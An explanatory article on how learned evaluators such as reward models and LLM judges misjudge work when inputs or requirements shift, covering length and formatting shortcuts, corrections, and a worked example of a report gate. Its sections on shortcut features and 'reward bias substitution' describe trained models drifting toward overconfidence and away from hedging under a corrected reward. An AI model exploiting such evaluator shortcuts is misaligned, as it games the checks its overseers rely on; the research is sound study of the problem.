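# Distribution shift in learned evaluators: why a judge calibrated on past data misjudges new task requirements

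## What a learned evaluator does and what can change around it

A learned evaluator is a model that scores or accepts work by a standard it learned from past examples. A consultancy might use one to decide which reports can go to a client, and AI developers use them to decide which of a language model's answers to reward during training. To set the standard, people sort good work from bad, or describe the difference and check the description on old cases. The evaluator then applies that standard to work that no person has read.

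In machine learning, distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives. Every predictive model faces it, but evaluators face an additional form because the definition of good work can change while the work itself stays the same. A gate is an evaluator that passes or rejects an item by comparing its score with a threshold. Suppose a gate learned from two years of ten-page reports with a background chapter, and management now wants two-page memos. The gate will probably reject the memos, with the same consistency that made people trust it. How hard it is to correct the gate depends first on where its standard is stored.

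### Where the standard sits

A trained classifier sorts items into categories such as acceptable and unacceptable, using a standard encoded in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how developers build one for content moderation. They curate thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a written policy and train the model to reproduce the labels. The classifier never receives the policy text, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples share and how they differ from the safe ones. Developers therefore have to retrain it when the policy changes. Such classifiers are fast and cost little to run, and OpenAI found that those trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its own models that read the policy directly.

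A reward model also keeps its standard in weights, but it learns from comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and from many such choices the model learns to give any single answer a number. The usual link between choices and numbers is a formula that *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on training models from human feedback, traces to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Write $R(q,a)$ for the reward that answer $a$ gets on prompt $q$. The probability that a person prefers answer $a_1$ to answer $a_2$ is then

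$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid q) = \sigma\big(R(q,a_1) - R(q,a_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward gap of zero between two answers gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

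Only differences between the rewards for answers to the same prompt matter. Adding 5 to every reward on one prompt and subtracting 3 from every reward on another would leave the formula's fit to the data unchanged. So a reward of 3.2 does not by itself show that an answer is good, and it need not mean the same thing on two prompts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to set a threshold. A good fit also does not show that the reward tracks quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that Bradley-Terry scores can perfectly represent a systematic preference for familiar formats. This is one way a shortcut (a feature that predicted past verdicts without being part of the requirement) can enter the score.

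The newest kind of evaluator is the judge, a language model that grades work. A prompted judge receives its grading standard as text when it is used. This text is usually a rubric, meaning the written grading criteria, and sometimes includes a few graded examples. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, compared five ways of setting up such judges on four sets of expert-graded work, including 235 argumentative essays by school students. The best results came from the simplest set-up, a single prompt containing the instructions, a description of what each score means, and the item to be graded. A set-up that let software tune the prompt and add synthetic graded examples did worse.

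Developers can also fine-tune a judge, which moves much of the standard back into the weights. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes common recipes that start with questions, pairs of responses and known correct verdicts. A stronger "teacher" model writes judgments on these, and developers train the new judge on the judgments that reached the correct verdict, often using the wrong ones as counterexamples.

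A prompted judge's standard depends on the model's weights as well as the text of the rubric. *Who Drifted* (2026) re-graded about 1,500 AI answers on five criteria under two separate changes. A stricter prompt for the same model lowered average scores by 0.043 to 0.152 on four of the criteria and raised them slightly on the fifth, verbosity. An unannounced upgrade to a newer version of the model had a smaller effect, raising scores by 0.022 to 0.072, but it did so with the rubric unchanged. The weights determine how the judge interprets words like "clear" and "thorough", and no one can read or edit that part of its standard.

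### From score to verdict

A gate turns a score into a yes or a no, most simply by comparing it with a threshold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists the common variants: the combined score of several graders must reach a threshold, every grader must pass the item, or the rule mixes the two. People choose the threshold separately from the model and can change it without retraining.

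A confusion matrix compares the gate's verdicts with the correct ones. The one below covers 1,000 reports, half of them acceptable, and uses error rates from the running example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 500 acceptable reports | 450 | 50 |
| 500 unacceptable reports | 150 | 350 |

The 50 acceptable reports that the gate rejected are false rejections, and the false rejection rate is their share of all acceptable reports, here 10%. The false acceptance rate is the share of unacceptable reports that the gate accepted, 150 out of 500 or 30%. Precision is calculated down a column of the table instead of across a row. It is the share of accepted reports that were acceptable, 450 out of 600 or 75%. Raising the threshold moves reports from the left column to the right in both rows, so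 false acceptances fall and false rejections rise. A threshold can avoid both errors only if the scores separate the two groups completely.

False rejections tend to be less visible than false acceptances. A client who receives a bad report complains, but no one may notice when the gate stops a good one. Lenders have long had this problem because applicants whom the old credit model rejected never get a loan, so their repayment records are missing when the lender builds the next model. A grader with fixed rules can also make this error. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on one benchmark, partly because a rigid grader required 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong. The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed the grading and task faults and made the software around the model less restrictive.

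### Two meanings of "calibrated"

People call an evaluator calibrated in two quite different senses, and a good deal of misplaced confidence comes from sliding between them.

In the statistical sense, scores are calibrated when they match probabilities. If the evaluator gives 0.8 to a hundred reports, about eighty of them should turn out to be acceptable. The way reward models are built does not guarantee this, for the reason above, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises adding a layer that converts rewards into probabilities when using a reward model for gating.

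Practitioners call a judge calibrated when they have compared its verdicts with those of human graders and found them close enough. Anthropic uses the word this way when it recommends calibrating judges against human experts. Similarly, the "calibration dataset" of Lee and colleagues is a sample graded by both people and the judge, which can be used to estimate the judge's error rates. Dev and colleagues compared judges with experts and found that their best judge came as close to the experts' scores as a small group of non-expert graders did, and sometimes closer. They still urge benchmark developers to check a judge against experts in the field before deploying it.

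Calibration and agreement with experts do not imply each other. If half the reports in a pile are acceptable, an evaluator that gives every report 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help decide which reports to accept. An evaluator that outputs only "accept" or "reject" can agree with experts 95% of the time without producing any probabilities to calibrate.

Both properties depend on a set of past items that people labeled under the requirement then in force. Anthropic suggests that once a grading system is robust, occasional human review is enough. That is sensible advice while the requirement stays the same, and an anchor set, a fixed batch of items with trusted human labels that the evaluator re-scores regularly, makes the check routine. But those labels reflect the requirement at the time people assigned them, even if nobody recorded the date.

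### Three kinds of shift

The dependence is easier to see in symbols. Let $x$ be the item, $r$ the requirement and $y$ the correct verdict, and write

$$y = s(x, r).$$

The verdict depends on both the item $x$ and the standard $r$. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same form, modeling a judge's output as conditional on the input, the evaluation context (such as a rubric) and the mode of grading. They point out that one answer can deserve different verdicts under different rules without any inconsistency. A classifier or reward model with its standard in the weights does not take $r$ as an input, so it computes a function of $x$ alone that approximates $s(x, r_{\text{old}})$.

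*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) provides the standard taxonomy of what can go wrong. They wrote it because the field's terminology was inconsistent, with papers defining "covariate shift" in contradictory ways. They use "dataset shift" for any case in which the joint distribution $P(x,y)$ of items and labels differs between training and use. This distribution factors as either $P(y \mid x)P(x)$ or $P(x \mid y)P(y)$, so shifts can be classified by which factor changed.

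**Input shift** (also called covariate shift) means that $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ does not. Suppose the report gate was trained on the London office's reports, and now the Singapore office sends its reports through as well. The new reports cover other industries and follow another house style, but the editors' requirements are the same. In principle, this need not make the gate less accurate. Amos Storkey's opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues) gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke but not the risk for a person with given habits, so a correct model stays correct. But a learned model is usually only roughly correct, and only where it had data, much as a straight line can fit one stretch of a curve well and miss the rest.

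Singh and colleagues isolated this kind of shift for judges. They trained judges on mathematics answers from older language models, which solved 17–26% of the problems on a single attempt, and tested them on answers from newer models, which solved 42–50%. Every test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer, so neither the standard for correctness nor the proportion of correct answers could change. Every judge they trained this way was less accurate on the newer models' answers.

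**Base-rate shift** (prior probability shift, or label shift) means that $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ does not. Suppose a team leader starts reading drafts before they reach the gate and discards three-quarters of the unacceptable ones, regardless of topic or style. The remaining reports in each class look as they did before, but the share of acceptable reports rises from 50% to 80%. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve this type for problems in which the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. A report's verdict follows from its content, so the pure case is somewhat idealised for a gate. It arises when an earlier step selects items only by quality.

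The idealisation is useful because it leaves the gate's error rates unchanged. The gate still rejects 10% of acceptable reports and accepts 30% of unacceptable ones, but the probability that a given verdict is correct changes. Out of the original thousand reports, 500 acceptable and 125 unacceptable ones now arrive. The gate accepts 450 of the acceptable reports and about 37 of the unacceptable ones, so precision rises from 75% to 92%. Rejections become less reliable, with 50 out of roughly 137 now mistaken, which is more than a third, up from one in eight. Lee and colleagues expect this situation to be common, since people label a calibration set once and keep it, while new work arrives in batches of varying quality.

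**Requirement change** (concept shift) means that $r$ changes, and with it $P(y \mid x)$. In the two-page memo example, the correct verdict on a given memo was "reject" on Friday and "accept" on Monday, after management had announced the new format. A requirement change moves reports between rows of the confusion matrix, whereas an adjustment to the gate moves them between columns. The gate's output doesn't show the change, because the same incoming reports still get the same scores.

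Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift the hardest type of shift that researchers had tackled. One reason is that the old labels remain true under input shift and base-rate shift, whereas a requirement change makes some of them false. Agreement on the past sample measures how often the evaluator's verdict equals $s(x, r_{\text{old}})$, but its usefulness now depends on how often the verdict equals $s(x, r_{\text{new}})$. The old labels record only $s(x, r_{\text{old}})$, so they can't be used to determine how many items' correct verdicts have changed or how often the evaluator is now wrong.

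Suppose a gate agreed with the editors on 95% of reports and its verdicts have not changed. If a new requirement reverses the correct verdict on 2% of those reports, agreement is now between 93% and 97%, depending on how many of the reversed reports the gate used to get right. If it reverses 30%, agreement is between 65% and 75%. The old figure of 95% is compatible with both cases. A prompted judge that receives a new rubric differs because its verdicts will change too, perhaps in the right direction, but the 95% was measured with the old prompt. Storkey argues more generally that a predictive model's good performance in the absence of shift does not establish that it is valid once shift occurs.

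The formal definition of concept shift holds $P(x)$ fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention cases in which $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ change together, but set them aside as rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. The claim that they are rarer looks doubtful for gates on written work. Authors read the announcement too, and within a week most of them will be writing short memos, so both the documents and the standard will differ from those in the gate's training data.

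## How length and headings come to stand in for quality

How the report gate scores two-page memos depends partly on how much weight it gives to length. If the reports the editors accepted over two years were mostly longer than the ones they sent back, length predicted their verdicts. Training tends to make the gate reward whatever predicts the verdict, so it may favor longer reports even though the editors never wrote down that good reports are long.

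### How a surface feature gains weight

Preferred answers tend to be longer in the data that developers train on. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared preferred and rejected answers in four large collections and found that the preferred ones were longer on average in all four. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous chatbots, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 chose between the answers, the averages were 325 and 239.

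Individual comparisons are much less one-sided. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of human choices, published by Anthropic, in which people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites nearly the same figure for two other collections, where a language model applying the principle "prefer the longer answer" reproduces 57.1% and 57.7% of people's choices.

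A modest majority like this is enough, for a reason that lies in the training formula. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = R(q,a_{\text{win}}) - R(q,a_{\text{lose}}),$$

where $a_{\text{win}}$ is the answer the person preferred. Suppose that part of the reward is $w\,\ell(a)$, a weight $w$ times the answer's length. Each pair then pushes $w$ up or down in proportion to

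$$\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\ell(a_{\text{win}})-\ell(a_{\text{lose}})\big).$$

The first factor is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice, so it is near 0 for pairs the model already predicts with confidence and 0.5 for pairs where it has no basis for choosing. The second factor is positive when the longer answer won. The weight on length therefore keeps growing as long as longer answers tend to win among the pairs the model can't yet predict. The calculation is the same whether or not people chose those answers because of their length.

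If a reward model could detect only which of two answers was longer, then given the 58% figure, its loss would be lowest at a reward gap of $\ln(0.58/0.42)$, or about 0.32, in favor of the longer answer. A real reward model also detects content, and the pairs it can judge by content stop adding to the length weight $w$. Most of $w$ should therefore come from pairs whose content is hard to judge, such as two fluent explanations, one of which contains a subtle error. People also most need an evaluator to judge content in these cases.

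Length is also easy to learn, because a model can register it without understanding any of the text. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used this in a training method that combines the outputs of two models trained together. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million, a higher learning rate, and random noise in its inputs that blurred the meaning of the words, so it could learn little except coarse patterns such as length. Once the small model had learned those patterns, the main model had less to gain from learning them too, and the researchers discarded the small model. The main model's rewards varied less with length than an ordinary reward model's. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, found related evidence in trained reward models. The neurons whose activity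 tracks surface features, such as length and exclamation marks, are mostly in the early layers, which process the text first.

Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. Shen and colleagues point out that a reward model that uses length as a shortcut can score almost perfectly on held-out data and still fail elsewhere, because annotators who favor long answers also favor them when labeling the test set. Testing a gate by its agreement with editors on past reports has the same weakness.

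### Bold text, lists and emojis

Evaluators come to favor formatting in the same way, and its effect is easier to isolate because researchers can remove it without changing the rest of the answer. Zhang and colleagues removed a given pattern from answers that contained it, which gave them 200 otherwise identical pairs per pattern. An evaluator indifferent to formatting would pick the formatted version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked it in 89.5% of the pairs for bold text, 86.75% for emojis and 75.75% for lists.

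A shortcut can also lower an item's score. FsfairX, an open reward model based on Llama 3, picked the version with bold text in 95.5% of pairs but the version with exclamation marks in only 28.5%. In its training data, exclamation marks were slightly more common among rejected answers (15.9%) than among preferred ones (15.4%). This half-point difference is in the same direction as the model's bias, but it is small for such a strong effect and may not fully explain it.

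The same researchers then measured how many formatted examples it takes to make a reward model prefer formatting. They deleted every answer containing bold text or lists from a set of comparisons, added a few pairs in which the formatted version won, and trained a new reward model on each mixture.

| Formatted pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
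| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Even the 0.70% mixtures contained no more than about 500 added pairs. These pairs were unusually effective because the two answers differed only in formatting, so the model could reduce its loss on them only by giving weight to formatting. Ordinary preference data are messier, so it would probably take more pairs to produce an equally strong bias. Filtering may not fully remove the bias, since the reward model in the top row still showed a slight bias toward bold text when its training data contained none.

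Rating specific qualities separately may reduce the bias toward format. Preferred and rejected answers differed less in format in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following separately, than in the other collections, which recorded only a general preference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the separate ratings explain the difference.

### Which evaluators still show it

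By 2026 the preference for length had weakened in many evaluators and reversed in some. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model unaffected by length would pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often in both versions. The oldest model, from the OpenAssistant project and built on the DeBERTa architecture, did no better than chance with the short version but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to pick the correct answer when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overshoot.

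On RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.611 for the DeBERTa model and 0.267 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which led the benchmark's leaderboard at the time. The Skywork model's correlation was positive even though it was one of the models that marked padding down in the math test. In a mixed collection, longer answers may be more complete, and some prompts call for longer answers than others, so reward can rise with length even in a model that penalizes padding.

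Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the second complication. Lamparth and colleagues used a small language model to generate 64 answers to each prompt, then calculated the correlation between reward and length within each set of 64.

| Reward model | Open-ended prompts | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | +0.134 | +0.022 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.024 |
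| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | +0.030 |

Only the DeBERTa model shows a clear preference for length on both open-ended and math prompts. The Skywork models show a weak preference on open-ended prompts, where more detail may improve the answer, and almost none on math.

A benchmark can hide a preference for length if its correct and incorrect options are equally long. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of short scenarios that call for a utilitarian judgment. Every model favored the longer scenario, and each additional token (a word or part of a word) raised a scenario's odds of winning by roughly 7 to 15%. But the two kinds of scenario averaged 14.4 and 14.7 words, so the preference hardly affected accuracy, which would have differed by at most 0.03 at equal length.

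Learned evaluators do much worse on tests that set style against substance. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which style favored the answer people had rejected. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model agreed with people on 22.9% of them, RM-Mistral-7B on 20.3%, and two reward models from the GRM family on 34.1% and 36.2%. InternLM2-7B did best, at 50.7%. The researchers chose the pairs for this conflict, so the figures don't measure performance on ordinary work, but they do suggest that evaluators often favor style over substance when the two conflict.

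For prompted judges, the measured preference for longer answers depends on how it is tested. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested, but cautions that this result comes from one rubric and one way of measuring length differences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a preference for longer answers in most of its five judges, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones.

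Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, noted that the usual test pads the worse of two answers, so a judge that penalizes padding passes easily by choosing the better one. They therefore padded the better answer as well, in 500 pairs, and told the judges to ignore length. All five language models from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) penalized the padding. Even after subtracting the changes that occurred when the researchers merely repeated a prompt, each model changed its verdict in more than 5% of cases. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the padding, which may also have made the better answers less clear, in which case some of the changed verdicts were reasonable.

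An older reward model would therefore probably mark the consultancy's new memos down for being short, while a 2026 judge might mark its old reports down for being wordy. The firm would have to test its own model to find out whether it favors long or short documents, because it can't infer this from the general reputation of such models.

### Taking length out of the score

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each character. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tried this on 33 reward models with a penalty of 0.001 per character. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.293 to 0.209. Reward models use different scales, so the same penalty is negligible for one and excessive for another.

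Their own method, post-hoc calibration, estimates the penalty from the model's scores. It assumes that the reward is the sum of a true reward and a term that depends only on length,

$$R(x) = R^{*}(x) + b(\ell(x)).$$

To estimate $b$ at a given length, the method fits a smooth curve through the scores of many items, giving most weight to items of similar length. The corrected score is the original score minus the height of the curve:

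$$R_{\text{cal}}(x) = R(x) - \hat{b}(\ell(x)).$$

Suppose a 400-word answer scores 2.0 and a 150-word answer scores 1.3, while the averages for those lengths are 1.6 and 0.7. Subtracting the averages gives corrected scores of 0.4 and 0.6, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. Calibration needs neither human labels nor retraining, and Huang and colleagues processed 300,000 scored items in 30 seconds on one processor. The average correlation dropped to 0.023. Combined with the simple penalty, the method raised scores on the first version of RewardBench by 3.11 points on average, and the few models that got worse lost about a point at most. The method also works for any other feature that can be counted. Correcting for the number of list elements in an answer raised scores by 1.86 points, and the researchers also applied the method to headings and bold text.

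Developers can also build the correction into training. Zhao and colleagues first train a reward model in the usual way and let it acquire the length bias. A small second model then learns to predict the reward from length alone. Call its prediction $\hat{r}(\ell)$. In the last stage, the reward model trains on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \big|\rho\big(R,\ \hat{r}(\ell)\big)\big|,$$

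where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The second term penalizes the reward model for being predictable from length. The two models take turns, eight training steps each, so that the prediction keeps up with the changing reward. The fitted curves were not straight lines. Reward rose steeply with length among short answers, flattened among long ones and sometimes dipped at the end, which is another reason why a fixed penalty per character fits badly. After the correction, accuracy fell on the pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer and rose on those in which they had preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell slightly, while language models trained with the corrected rewards did better in comparisons that control for length.

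The remaining methods intervene inside a finished reward model when it scores an item. Shinoda and colleagues look for neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with a surface feature such as length, paragraph breaks or bold text. They then fix those neurons at their median values $m^{*}$ and compare two items by

$$R(x_1, m^{*}) - R(x_2, m^{*}),$$

which approximates the difference in reward if the items did not differ in those features. Fewer than 2% of the neurons are involved.

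Fein and colleagues work on the final internal representation of an answer, a long list of numbers $h$ from which the model calculates the reward. They average $h$ over padded correct answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the result to a direction $p$ of length one that stands for verbosity. Then they delete the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

This cut the correlation on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067 in the DeBERTa model. It raised the correlation from 0.267 to 0.305 in the Skywork Llama model, which had been penalizing padding. Average accuracy over the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

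Liu and colleagues leave $h$ alone and edit the weights that turn it into a reward. If $R = u^{\top}h + b$, they replace $u$ with

$$u' = u - t\,\frac{u^{\top}c}{c^{\top}c}\,c,$$

where $c$ is the direction associated with a feature and $t$ sets the strength. For a linear reward formula and $t=1$, this is the same operation as deleting direction $c$ from $h$. Their addition is to prepare such edits for several features and choose among them for each new dataset, using only the answers and their original scores. Average accuracy over five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark in which style and correctness conflict, and by 18 points on the Chatbot Arena pairs. The Skywork 1.7B model still agreed with people on only 39.7% of those pairs.

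### What else the corrections remove

Length is sometimes a sign of quality. When *Judging the Judges* cut answers short, all five judges preferred the complete version in 88 to 100% of cases. That preference is reasonable, but post-hoc calibration could still remove it, because the method assumes that true quality does not depend on length. If detailed answers are better on average, the curve that the method subtracts includes some real differences in quality.

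Results on RM-Bench show the size of the exchange. In its easy part the correct answer also has the more elaborate style, and in its hard part the incorrect one does. Shinoda and colleagues report these accuracies for FsfairX:

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Post-hoc calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
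| Fixing neurons at medians | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Calibration reversed FsfairX's style bias here instead of removing it. The model had done much better when style favored the correct answer, and after calibration it did much better when style opposed it, with the same overall accuracy. The neuron method avoids trading accuracy in one case for accuracy in the other, but only because it barely changes this model. On GRM, a smaller reward model, it gained 1.9 points on the hard part and lost 0.5 on the easy part, which is a better tradeoff but a small improvement.

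Researchers disagree about whether losing accuracy on pairs with a longer preferred answer is a real loss. Zhao and colleagues say it isn't, since a model that always picked the longer answer would get every such pair right without understanding anything. That is true, but some of the lost successes may still have reflected real judgment. One can test this with prompts on which people prefer the longer answer because the task calls for detail. Lamparth and colleagues cite such a test by Bu and colleagues from 2025. Balancing the training data by length and separating length from quality within the model both weakened the correlation with length, but both also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts that called for detail. Suppressing the length preference uniformly therefore seems to remove some real judgment along with the shortcut.

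A second problem arises from pooling scores across prompts. Training constrains only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so reward models can score some prompts higher than others for no good reason. A curve fitted to all the scores together mixes these arbitrary differences with the real effect of length. When Lamparth and colleagues applied post-hoc calibration to five reward models on open-ended prompts, the average strength of the pooled correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and for three of the five models the correlation changed from positive to negative. On math problems, the average within-prompt strength rose from 0.076 to 0.096, and when the AllenAI model chose the best of 64 answers, the share of correct choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Deleting a verbosity direction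 brought the within-prompt correlations closer to zero on average for both kinds of prompt, but the AllenAI model still made worse choices on the open-ended prompts.

### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Correcting one feature can increase the influence of another, an effect that Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training a 3-billion-parameter language model to earn high rewards from the Skywork Llama model, minus a penalty for length:

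$$R'(x) = R(x) - \lambda\,\frac{n(x)}{100},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. They used three penalty strengths with four training runs each.

| | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct on open factual questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |

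The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less often right on open questions. A multiple-choice test showed no change. The overconfidence and errors probably arose because the penalty discouraged hedging, which adds words. Fein and colleagues found that reward models were already biased against hedging, with accuracy dropping by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

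The experiment used one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and with only four runs the 41% is uncertain (95% interval: 29% to 52%). The researchers also did not directly test whether the rewards depended more on confidence after the change. However, runs without the penalty stayed at the original level, so the penalty caused the damage, not the training itself.

The accompanying theory predicts when to expect such effects. Consider three features of an answer: length, another shortcut such as confidence, and true quality. In a simple version the score is the sum of the three, and the features of the untrained model's answers follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Training raises the score, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started. It then shifts the average features by $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $c$ lists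 the weight of each feature in the score. Taking length out of the score changes $c$ from $(1,1,1)$ to $(0,1,1)$. Compared with training on the uncorrected score, the other two averages change by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\Sigma_{13}}{\beta}.$$

If the model's confident answers tend to be short, $\Sigma_{12}$ is negative and the correction raises confidence. If its good answers tend to be long, $\Sigma_{13}$ is positive and the correction lowers quality.

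Both covariances are properties of the model in training, and a fixed benchmark for evaluators contains neither. The same corrected evaluator can therefore improve one language model and harm another, even though its benchmark results are the same in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They recommend testing a corrected evaluator with at least two different language models and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in what it selects. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported information to rule out substitution.

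Something similar can happen when the evaluator itself is repaired. Park and colleagues fine-tuned FsfairX on data meant to remove several known biases. When Zhang and colleagues tested the result, its preference for bold text had fallen from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists had risen from 68.5% to 84%. A gate that only screens finished reports doesn't train a language model, but report writers will learn what gets through. Once length no longer helps, they have more reason to pursue whatever still does.

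### A neutral score and a rule about length

Suppose a correction works perfectly and the report gate's score no longer depends on length. Post-hoc calibration aims for this quite literally, by making the average corrected score the same at every length:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{cal}}(x) \mid \ell(x)\big] = \text{constant}.$$

Under management's new rule, anything over two pages is unacceptable. The correct verdict now depends on length, but the correction has removed length from the score. If a two-page memo and a ten-page report are otherwise equally good, the neutral gate gives them the same score and accepts or rejects both, whatever the threshold. If the memo is good enough to accept, one of those verdicts must be wrong, because the new rule requires rejecting the report. The same would happen with headings if the firm began to require a summary under its own heading. Whether a feature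 is only a shortcut depends on the requirement, so the gate should be neutral toward a feature only while the requirement doesn't depend on it.

The correction would still help the memos somewhat, since they would no longer lose points for being short. However, post-hoc calibration needs plenty of scored items at every length, and if the gate has scored only ten-page reports, there is no average to subtract at two pages. The firm could refit the curve once memos arrive, but the new curve would attribute every difference in score between memos and reports to length, including differences caused by any real faults the memos share. Removing a length direction inside the model avoids that mistake, but a gate that learned to reward a background chapter can still mark the memos down for lacking one.

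## How a learned pattern turns into false rejections

A gate can score good content highly and still reject almost every good memo, because its overall score depends so heavily on the old format. People who read only the accepted memos may hardly notice the problem. An invented example with simple numbers shows how both happen.

### A gate with two cues

Suppose the consultancy's gate looks for two cues in a report. The first is a content cue, such as a recommendation supported by figures, which appears in 80% of good reports and 20% of bad ones. The second is headings, which appear in 90% of good reports and 30% of bad ones. The editors never asked for headings, but the gate learned from their past verdicts that headings predict acceptance. Assume that half of the reports are good and that the cues are independent within each class, so a good report is equally likely to contain the content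 cue with or without headings.

The gate uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a report is good. It starts from even odds and multiplies them by one ratio per cue, which is the cue's frequency among good reports divided by its frequency among bad ones. For a report with both cues,

$$\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} = \frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.9}{0.3} = 12,$$

which corresponds to a probability of 12/13, or 0.92. If the headings are missing, the second ratio becomes 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, because 10% of good reports and 70% of bad ones lack headings. The odds fall to 4/7 and the probability to 0.36. Missing headings therefore count against a report more than the content cue counts in its favor.

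With a threshold of 0.5, the gate accepts only reports that have both cues. Both cues appear in 72% of the good reports and 6% of the bad ones, so the gate falsely rejects 28% of good reports. That is a lot, but 92% of the reports it accepts are good.

Management now asks for short memos, and most writers stop using headings. Only 5% of good memos and 5% of bad ones still have them. Half of the memos are still good, and the content cue is as common in each class as before. The gate keeps its old ratios and still requires both cues, so it accepts 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of the good memos and 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of the bad ones. False rejections rise from 28% to 96% of good memos.

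| Cues present | Gate's probability of "good" | Good reports | Bad reports | Good memos | Bad memos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content and headings | 0.92 | 72% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| Headings only | 0.43 | 18% | 24% | 1% | 4% |
| Content only | 0.36 | 8% | 14% | 76% | 19% |
| Neither | 0.03 | 2% | 56% | 19% | 76% |

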